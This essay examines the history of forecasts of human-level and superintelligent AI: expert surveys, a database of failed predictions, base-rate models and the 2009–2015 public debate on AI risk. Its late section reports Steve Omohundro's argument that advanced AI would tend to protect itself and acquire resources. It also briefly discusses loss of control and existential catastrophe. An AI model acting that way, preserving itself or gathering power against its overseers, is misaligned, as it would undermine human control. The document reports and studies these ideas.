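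Both figures leave out people who ticked "never". Only a few did so for the 50% date, but 28 of the 170 did for the 90% date, and leaving them out makes the group look more confident than it was. The median of 2075 means that half of the other 142 were 90% confident of human-level machines by then, but those 71 people are only 42% of all 170. If "never" counted as later than any year on the list, the 90% median would be after 2075.

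### Superintelligence and its effects

Respondents then had to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. They estimated the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of its arrival. They also estimated how likely the overall effect on humanity was to be extremely good, good, neutral, bad or extremely bad. The figures below are medians for superintelligence and averages for bad outcomes.

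| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad outcome | Extremely bad only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 75% | 31% | 18% |

The choice of sample made more difference to the estimates for superintelligence than to the dates for human-level machines. The groups' 50% dates for human-level machines were at most ten years apart. Their median probabilities for superintelligence within thirty years after that ranged from 50% in the TOP100 group, the most-cited researchers, to near certainty in the AGI group. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level machines. This is a fair summary of the combined figure of 75%, but not of the TOP100 group's median.

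None of the groups expected a jump within two years, and even the AGI group gave it only a 15% chance. The respondents therefore mostly did not share the belief in a very sudden intelligence explosion.

All four groups thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one. The TOP100 group gave 60% to the two good options together and 8% to an extremely bad outcome, which the questionnaire described as an "existential catastrophe". An 8% chance of that is high for a technology people are building on purpose. The abstract presents these answers as opinions about the move to superintelligence, although respondents had to assume only that human-level machines would exist.

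### Which methods looked promising

Before giving any dates, respondents chose from a list one or more research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom put this question first to make people think about what such a machine would require.

| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that integrate many mental abilities | 42.0% |
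| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods currently unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

The poll began in November 2012, a month after the ImageNet result. More than a third of the respondents chose neural networks, and the same was true of fast hardware and of large datasets. These three together turned out to be behind the progress of the following decade, but more respondents chose the study of human thought than any of them. The groups differed most on whole brain emulation, which was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and nobody in the TOP100 group.

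The approaches people chose had no noticeable connection with the dates they gave, though one might expect someone relying on an unknown method to allow more time than someone who thought existing methods would be enough. About thirty people ticked "no method will ever contribute", yet only seven thought the chance of human-level machines would never reach 50%. Some of the thirty may have misread the option, but the dates still do not seem to have come from any detailed picture of how researchers would build such machines.

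The source of the experts' dates is hard to establish. Muehlhauser suspects that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it 10 to 50 years ahead, because anything sooner seems to need a clear plan and anything later seems overconfident. He also thinks that Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts based on computing power influenced many experts. If so, the agreement between the polls and those forecasts does not independently confirm either.

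### The surveys since 2016

Müller and Bostrom hoped that someone would repeat their exact questionnaire. Instead, researchers led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts began a new series of surveys in 2016 with a much larger and better-defined sample, people who had published papers at leading AI conferences. Grace's team defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a far stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which required machines to do most professions as well as a typical person.

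Respondents also estimated when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

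The figures up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who fitted a curve to each person's probabilities and averaged the curves, rather than taking a median of the dates people gave. If three people give chances of 10%, 50% and 90% for the same year, the combined chance is 50%.

AI Impacts published the latest survey results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were 21 months old when published, so they predate most of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

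The expected wait for "every task" fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, breaking the older pattern in which the machine was always a few decades away. Until the summer of 2022, the wait shrank mostly because time had passed, since the expected date moved only from 2061 to 2060. ChatGPT appeared that November, and a year later the expected date was 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the previous one, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new conferences had much the same opinions as the others. Experts evidently changed their minds after seeing what language models could do, which few had anticipated.

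In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the date forecast by the 49 people who had also answered in 2016 initially appeared to move in the other direction, from 2062 to 2076. But according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 survey had changed many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. The new wording may therefore explain part of the apparent delay.

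Opinions about what would follow human-level machines changed less. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within thirty, close to the TOP100 group's figures a decade earlier. However, Portfolio reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when the average was 18%.

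### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys are large enough to test whether the way a question is asked changes the answers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a machine that could do every task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the probability of such a machine by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's, although a person with a settled opinion should give equivalent answers to both versions.

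The polls of 2011 and 2012–13 used only the version of the question that fixes the probabilities and asks for years. In every AI Impacts survey up to 2023, that version produced earlier dates than the one that fixes the years and asks for probabilities. The median of 2040, and the TOP100 group's 2050, would probably have been later if Müller and Bostrom had used the second version.

The difference between tasks and occupations is even larger. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so, yet in 2023 researchers' forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name one that machines would be among the last to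 take over. Thinking about concrete jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for "every task" moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay, moved only one year earlier on average. Some of the narrower tasks were already expected soon, so their dates had little room to move. But the size of the difference suggests that respondents did not base their date for "every task" on their dates for particular tasks.

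Poll results still depend heavily on definitions and samples. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of 103 researchers polled by Cybernews in October 2026 thought AGI already existed. The poll's definition of AGI required only the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, whereas the AI Impacts surveys ask about every task.

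### The 10% forecast for 2022

In the combined results of the 2012–13 polls, the median year for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2022. By the end of that year, no machine could do most human professions. This is consistent with the forecast, because someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen.

The outcome is still slight evidence against the forecast. A person who gave the event a 10% chance put the chance of what actually happened at 90%, while a sceptic who gave it 1% put that chance at 99%. The result therefore favours the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1, and an observer who had trusted both equally should now give the sceptic 52% of that trust. The number of respondents does not strengthen the evidence, because they were all forecasting the same event. Testing whether experts' 10% forecasts come true about one time in ten would require such forecasts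 for many different events.

For the same reason, ChatGPT's release in the last weeks of 2022 does not show that the experts had foresight. ChatGPT was impressive, but it did not meet their definition, and few of them had described anything like it.

The computer scientists polled in 1972 are easier to judge because they gave a number of years instead of probabilities. Of the 62 respondents, 37 chose fifty years or less, and those periods had all passed by the end of 2022. The 25 who chose more than fifty years have not been wrong so far, but their answer had no upper limit, so it could hardly be proved wrong.

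The next test of the 2012–13 poll will come in 2040, its 50% date for human-level machines. If such machines exist by then, the result will favour a 50% forecast over a sceptic's 10% forecast by five to one. If they do not, it will favour the sceptic's forecast by only 1.8 to 1 (0.9 ÷ 0.5).

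## What the record of failed forecasts shows

Nobody can properly score the 2012–13 poll until 2040. But people had been publishing forecasts of human-level machines since the 1950s, and by 2014 some of the predicted dates had passed. A large enough collection of these forecasts might show whether the forecasters knew anything about the date, and whether they tended to err in one direction.

### The 2012 database

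*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected them for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions indicated when human-level AI would arrive.

The forecasts came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single date. He used the year a forecaster gave with a 50% chance, the midpoint of a range, or the median expert's date if a source reported several opinions. He used the date unchanged if someone had forecast only a machine weaker or stronger than human-level AI.

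Such rules can distort what people meant. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes one person who expects AI in about 100 years and another who expects it within about 100 years. They probably have similar dates in mind, but Armstrong's method could place their forecasts fifty years apart. AI Impacts cleaned the collection, cutting it from 95 forecasts to 65, and recorded the date from which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median was 2037, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method. That difference is much smaller than the disagreement among the forecasters, whose dates were often fifty years apart.

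Armstrong and Sotala tested four ideas about the forecasts, and later work changed some of their answers.

| Idea | Answer in 2012 | After later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts cluster about 20 years ahead | Yes | True mainly of AGI researchers and futurists |
| Experts forecast differently from non-experts | No | Unsupported, because of a spreadsheet error |
| Failed forecasts resemble the rest | Yes | True, but misleading |
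| People expect AI just before their own deaths | No | Confirmed |

According to the Maes–Garreau law, forecasters predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. In the cleaned data, AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, although the law implies that older people would predict much shorter waits.

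### Experts and non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after their forecast. The two groups' forecasts looked so similar that expertise seemed to make no difference. Armstrong and colleagues repeated this conclusion in 2014.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. The public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, but it did have one for forecasts that relied on "expert authority", with exactly 62 entries. This label apparently covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and outsiders who relied on what experts thought. An expert who used a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, and the "experts" included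 Brad Darrach, the journalist who had exaggerated Shakey's abilities. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

AI Impacts had separately sorted the forecasters by their research areas and activities, and Armstrong calculated how far in the future each group predicted AI would arrive.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
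| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He still saw a clear preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". But for AI researchers outside AGI, the percentages correspond to about six people against five, too small a difference to show a cluster. The groups also differ a good deal, contrary to the original finding, although all are small.

Among forecasts made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may have known something the others did not. But people who already expect success soon are also more likely to become AGI researchers, as AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* points out. This selection could make AGI researchers' forecasts up to about two decades too early. The data cannot separate its effect from that of real knowledge, so they do not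 show which group was right.

### Failed forecasts and the rest

Fifteen of the forecasts had failed by 2012. Their waiting times had much the same spread as those of the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow.

Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people forecast AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three sets of ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year sets and one of the thirty-year sets. Ten-year forecasts therefore make up half of the failures but only a third of all forecasts. Because short forecasts fail first, failed forecasts should be shorter than the rest if forecasting habits have stayed the same. If the two groups are similar in length, later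 forecasters must have predicted shorter waits than earlier ones did.

Comparing all the early forecasts with all the late ones is a better test. AI Impacts found that forecasts from before and after 2000 predicted similar waiting times, and that the largest difference between them could easily be due to chance. This gives some support to Armstrong and Sotala's suspicion, since one might expect forecasters who were learning from events to change their estimates.

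### Who published forecasts

Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned collection came from three sources. The earliest AI scientists made five, all before 1971. A close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s made 18. Another 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, including the one in which Nilsson gave his three dates. Muehlhauser counts 29 remaining forecasts, but that would make the total 75. The correct number is probably 19, which fits his percentage, since 46 of 65 is 71%.

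The 65 forecasts are therefore far from independent. The futurists talked to one another, and Kruel published most of his interviews on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI. MIRI had also commissioned the search for forecasts. Muehlhauser suspects that people from other networks, such as machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. The cluster at around twenty years may partly reflect what a few groups of acquaintances believed.

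People who expect AI soon also have more reason to say so in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that surprising claims make better books and that people worry more about the near future. If ten people write about the world in 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it by 2050 are likely to mention it.

The way people collected the forecasts added to the problem. Kurzweil had bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original database included his side of the bet but not that of his opponent, Mitchell Kapor. It also included several forecasts of 70 years from a group who had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", but left out those who gave the other two answers.

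To estimate the effect of these biases, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys' median dates ranged from two years earlier than those of the statements to 23 years later, and the typical difference was less than a decade. That difference is too small to explain why the early forecasts failed, but it is a reason to trust a survey more than a collection of quotations.

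The difference may have been larger in the early years. The six public forecasts from before 1980 in the cleaned collection all put AI less than thirty years away, while the median answer in the 1972 poll was fifty years. *Self assessment in expert AI predictions* also finds the polled scientists much more pessimistic than people who volunteered a forecast. The field's reputation for wild optimism therefore comes in large part from the few researchers who published dates.

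### The receding date

Bostrom's remark that the expected date recedes by one year every year means that the expected wait has stayed constant. He called two decades a "sweet spot" for forecasters because it is soon enough to attract attention but far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine. A technology that will change the world within fifteen years, by contrast, probably already exists in a laboratory. Twenty years may also be about as long as a typical forecaster has left to work, so a wrong prediction poses little risk to the forecaster's reputation.

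If the wait had stayed constant, later forecasts should have predicted waits about as long as earlier ones did. AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a forecast and the length of the wait. The year therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the wait (0.13²), which is consistent with Bostrom's remark. However, most of the forecasts date from a single period of about twenty years, so the correlation is a poor test of a claim that covers seventy years.

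The older forecasts fit the remark less well. All six from before 1980 predicted waits shorter than the collection's median of thirty years. If the early forecasters had been no different from later ones, the chance of this would have been one in 64. The typical wait in public forecasts therefore seems to have grown after the 1960s, so the predicted date moved later by more than a year each year. There are too few forecasts from 1971 to 1992 to tell when this happened.

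Since 2016 the pattern has reversed, and the dates forecast in large surveys of AI researchers have moved closer. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) also reported that its forecasters' timelines had become slightly shorter. Bostrom's remark fairly described the public forecasts of the two decades before his book, but the pattern was never certain to continue.

### Why expertise may not help

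Psychologists have found, according to Armstrong and Sotala's summary, that experts do best when a task is repetitive and predictable, when they can break it into parts, and when they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters have most of these advantages. If they give a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, they can count how many were wet and adjust their later forecasts.

Someone who forecast in 2012 that human-level machines would arrive in 2040 has to wait up to 28 years to learn whether the forecast was right, and gets only one result. Armstrong and Sotala found only one feature of the task that clearly favoured the forecasters, which was that everyone expected errors.

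AI researchers also had no agreed way to divide the problem into parts, so they could not estimate the total time by adding up the time for each part, as a builder can with the foundations, walls and roof of a house. Respondents to the 2012–13 poll did not even agree on which approaches looked promising.

AI was hard to forecast mainly because nobody knew what obstacles remained. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes mainly labour and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games often come out late, but their announced release dates are seldom absurd, even though making a game is creative work. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. They at least know exactly what they have to prove, whereas AI researchers did not know which insights they lacked.

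Forecasts based on computing power treat AI as what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", a problem that yields predictably to work and money, rather than one that requires new insight. They accepted this assumption only if the forecaster could show that no new insight was needed, and they thought whole brain emulation was one of the few approaches for which anyone had made a convincing case. The success of language models doesn't fit neatly into either category. Companies could improve the models predictably by spending enormous sums, but only because researchers had already found attention and other ideas whose timing nobody had predicted.

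Forecasters can improve their chances by making explicit models and predicting intermediate steps, which gives them some feedback before the final date. They should let other people judge their predictions, though. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book and found his record surprisingly good but his own assessment of it very inaccurate.

### What failure alone implies

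By 2014, every forecast of human-level machines that had come due had failed, as must be the case for any event that has not yet happened. However many forecasts failed, together they show only that human-level machines did not exist by then. Bostrom concluded that the problem was harder than the pioneers had foreseen, which leaves open how much harder. One can calculate how much the absence of such machines by 2014 should lower anyone's expectations.

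The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for events that have the same unknown chance of happening at every trial. If all values of that chance seem equally likely at the start, then after n failures and no successes the chance of success at the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Counting each year from 1957 to 2014 as a trial gives 58 failures, so the chance of success in 2015 would have been 1 in 60. The chance of failing in all 36 years from 2015 to 2050 is:

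59/60 × 60/61 × … × 94/95 = 59/95 ≈ 62%

That leaves a 38% chance of human-level machines by 2050. However, the rule starts from an absurd assumption. Before any failures, n is 0, so the rule gives a 50% chance of success in 1957 alone, which is more optimistic than even Simon was.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) forecast AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His formula starts with the chance of success in the first year, which the user chooses. If that chance is 1 in X, the chance for the next year is 1 in (X + n) after n years of failure. The table applies the formula to two 36-year periods, one starting in 1957 and the other in 2015, so the columns differ because of the 58 years of failure between those dates.

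| Chance in the first year | Success by 1992, judged in 1956 | Success by 2050, judged at the end of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 97% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 19% |
| 1 in 300 | 11% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5% | 3.3% |

The field's failures should greatly change the forecast of someone who had expected success at once, but hardly change that of someone who had expected the work to take centuries. A sceptic who gave AGI only a 3% chance by 2050 would have to base that figure mostly on a belief that the problem was extremely hard, rather than on those failures, and could have held that belief just as well in 1956.

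In the discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a reader objected that it makes no sense to talk about the chance of success at a "first trial". The number is easier to interpret over a longer period. In Davidson's model, a chance of 1 in 300 in the first year means about even odds of success within the first 300 years. Davidson chose his values by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and he favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The choice of value is still a matter of judgement, and it makes a sixfold difference to the result for 2050.

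Calendar years are also a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2014 than in 1957. Davidson calculated a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he treated each calendar year as a trial and set the first-year chance at 1 in 300. His central estimate rose to 8% when he defined trials by growth in the number of researchers, and to 15% when he used growth in computing power. Both were increasing quickly, so the coming years would contain more trials than the same number of past years. Combining these versions, with some allowance for AGI being impossible, he estimated a chance of about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

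Under Laplace's rule, the forecast date also recedes with each year of failure. At the end of 2014, the rule gave even odds of success by 2073, 59 years away. One more year without success would move that date to 2075. Davidson's version, with one calendar year per trial, also moves the date back two years for each year without success, the rate at which Good's forecasts receded in the 1960s.

Davidson meant his figures as a starting point. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had yet built AGI. Such a person would not know about the ImageNet result or language models. Anyone who used the 8% unchanged in 2026 would be ignoring most of the relevant evidence.

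### Forecasts that were too cautious

Several well-known forecasts since 2012 have underestimated the pace of AI progress, unlike those of the 1960s, which overestimated it. Go programs beat the best players about five years earlier than Bostrom's extrapolation suggested. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' estimate of when machines will be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier.

The AI Digest, a website about AI, collected a more systematic set of forecasts by asking 421 people to predict various measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped to check the forecasts. The first five measures in the table are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

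| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: computer security problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
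| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, though some were helped by results for OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% while the survey was open. They clearly underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld. They overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, but an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that some of the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions, which may have lowered the scores.

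The forecasters underestimated revenue most, predicting little more than half the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used an old number for OpenAI. But even from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion, the growth that many of them expected, two to three times a year, would have given at most $19.2 billion. They underestimated revenue even though they were among the people most optimistic about AI progress, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

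People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year did not show whose long-range forecasts to believe. Benchmark forecasts also have advantages that Armstrong and Sotala found missing from forecasts of human-level machines, such as a recent trend to extrapolate and a result within months. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* raises a similar doubt about "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It notes that they have succeeded mainly on short-range political and economic questions, with limited evidence that their success extends to AI or to the distant future.

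The early and recent errors concern different things, so they do not cancel out. Simon and Minsky set too early a date for machines that could do nearly everything, while the forecasters of 2025 were too cautious about particular tests and sales. Benchmark scores could rise faster than expected while machines that can do most jobs still arrive late. But someone who concluded in 2014 that AI forecasts are always too early, and added ten years to each one, would have been badly wrong about Go. The record supports widening the range of dates, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended, more than it supports moving the whole range later.

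## How the history was used for and against concern, 2009–2015

Most AI researchers of the 2000s did not want to add to the record of failed forecasts. Nils Nilsson, whom Bostrom quotes, complained that concern for "respectability" had a "stultifying effect" on some of them. He had heard colleagues argue that AI had finally made solid progress and that researchers should not risk the field's reputation again. He thought this had led to too much work on tools that help people think and too little on machines with human-level intelligence. Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston, who had long run MIT's AI laboratory, made similar complaints.

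Nilsson was probably right that researchers had become less ambitious, but their caution did not stop progress. The ImageNet contest was the kind of narrow, measurable work he thought the field had too much of, and it led to the methods behind today's more general systems. His complaint also makes the silence of mainstream researchers hard to interpret, because someone who privately expected human-level machines by 2040 had little to gain from saying so.

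A small group broke with this caution. They adopted the name "artificial general intelligence" to distinguish their goal from narrow AI, and from 2008 they held regular conferences. At the first, Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced AI system would tend to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because these things help with almost any goal. Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The group had few results at the time, and most other researchers ignored it.

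### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the long-term questions. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel of 25 researchers, including himself. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists among them Andrew Ng, then at Stanford, and David Waltz, who had made one of the few forecasts of human-level machines published between 1971 and 1992.

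The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), played down the parallel. The biologists had met urgently, during a moratorium on some of their experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of their field "somewhat disappointing".

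The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One of its three subgroups suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But in their interim report, Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation or estimate how unlikely the outcomes were. The closest they came to giving a reason was a remark about slow progress, which is relevant to when very capable machines might arrive but has little bearing on what would happen afterwards.

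The panel's practical advice was less dismissive. Its members agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could judge how likely one was. The panel also warned that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to improve malicious software, although the chairs knew of no such case.

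Opinion changed within about five years. In his lecture slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the panel saw a need for careful study but no great urgency, and found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. He then reports that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. This was a large change to base on a few years of results, and similar evidence had misled researchers in the 1950s. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running study of AI's effects on society back to the panel.

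### Bostrom's conclusions about timing

In his 2014 book, Bostrom took the field's failures as evidence that the problem was hard, but not that it was insoluble. He added that problems that look hopelessly complicated sometimes have simple solutions, though he thought the reverse was probably more common.

He also pointed out that people had been wrong in both directions. Sceptics had repeatedly said machines would "never" do things that they later did. Researchers had more often underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world and overrated their own favourite methods.

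Bostrom was equally cautious about the polls. He thought they could not support a strong conclusion because of their small samples, the way respondents were selected and, above all, the unreliability of the respondents' opinions. He drew only the weak conclusion that it may be reasonable to think human-level machines have "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, and some chance of arriving much earlier or much later. He added that superintelligence might follow fairly soon afterwards, and that the outcome could be anything from extremely good to human extinction. He thought this was enough to make the subject "worth a closer look".

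Bostrom gave a higher probability than poll respondents did to human-level machines arriving late, but also to superintelligence following soon after them. He thought a 10% chance that human-level machines would still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. He also thought a very good or very bad outcome was more likely than a mixed one.

The two adjustments to the timing have opposite effects. The medians of the most-cited researchers imply at least a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2080. Bostrom gave no figures of his own, but suppose someone lowers the chance of human-level machines by 2050 from 50% to 40% and raises the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of them from 50% to 80%. The minimum then rises from 25% to 32% (0.4 × 0.8). A person could therefore expect human-level machines later than the experts did and still think superintelligence by 2080 more likely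 than they did.

This argument depends mostly on the step from human-level machines to superintelligence, and the polls provide very little information about that step. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a favourable review, Brundage (2015) thought the book hardly settled whether the step would be fast. He cites Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster. He also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, who suggested that AI research might one day hit a "wall" of growing complexity that limits human intelligence too. Machines might then be as clever as people and know much more, without being superintelligent.

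### How the subject reached a wider audience

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported price of at least $400 million. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis made the sale conditional on Google setting up an AI ethics board. Google did not disclose who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether it had any influence. But the purchase gave a company openly trying to build general intelligence the backing of one of the world's richest firms, and the condition suggested that its founders thought the technology might need special oversight.

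That spring, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote a short newspaper article prompted by *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist whose mind continues in a computer. They argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. They wrote that no law of physics prevents matter from performing more advanced computations than a brain does. They compared the lack of preparation to hearing from a superior alien civilisation that it would arrive in a few decades, and replying only that we would leave the lights on.

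Russell's alien analogy is vivid but unfair in one respect, because the aliens have announced roughly when they will arrive, while past AI forecasts provide no reliable timing. His reputation mattered more than the analogy, since he co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he recalled that the textbook's first edition, two decades earlier, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" He had written it because AI researchers did not seem to be thinking about the question.

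Bostrom's book appeared in the summer of 2014, and celebrities soon did more than the book to publicise the subject. Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI potentially "our biggest existential threat". The British magazine Prospect said there was no particular reason to give their views much credence, because neither was an AI expert. Bill Gates then said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", as InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* reported.

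In the first days of January 2015, researchers met with Bostrom and Musk at a private conference in Puerto Rico. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, called the conference unprecedented and found it remarkable that someone as famous as Musk would speak at a meeting on AI ethics. That month Russell drafted an open letter recommending more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

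The letter's wording was so mild that a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory expected. It gave no date for human-level machines, and a researcher could support it while thinking only about self-driving cars. The accompanying research agenda presented the AAAI panel as a forerunner, even though the panel had been sceptical about an intelligence explosion. The letter's main achievement was probably to make the subject respectable. It also came with $10 million from Musk for research, and by the end of March about 300 groups had applied for grants.

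### Brooks on performance and competence

The publicity annoyed several people who built AI systems. Rodney Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), a post reprinted by Robohub, he told everyone to relax and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought a malevolent AI would need intentions of its own, a direct understanding of the world and a deep understanding of people.

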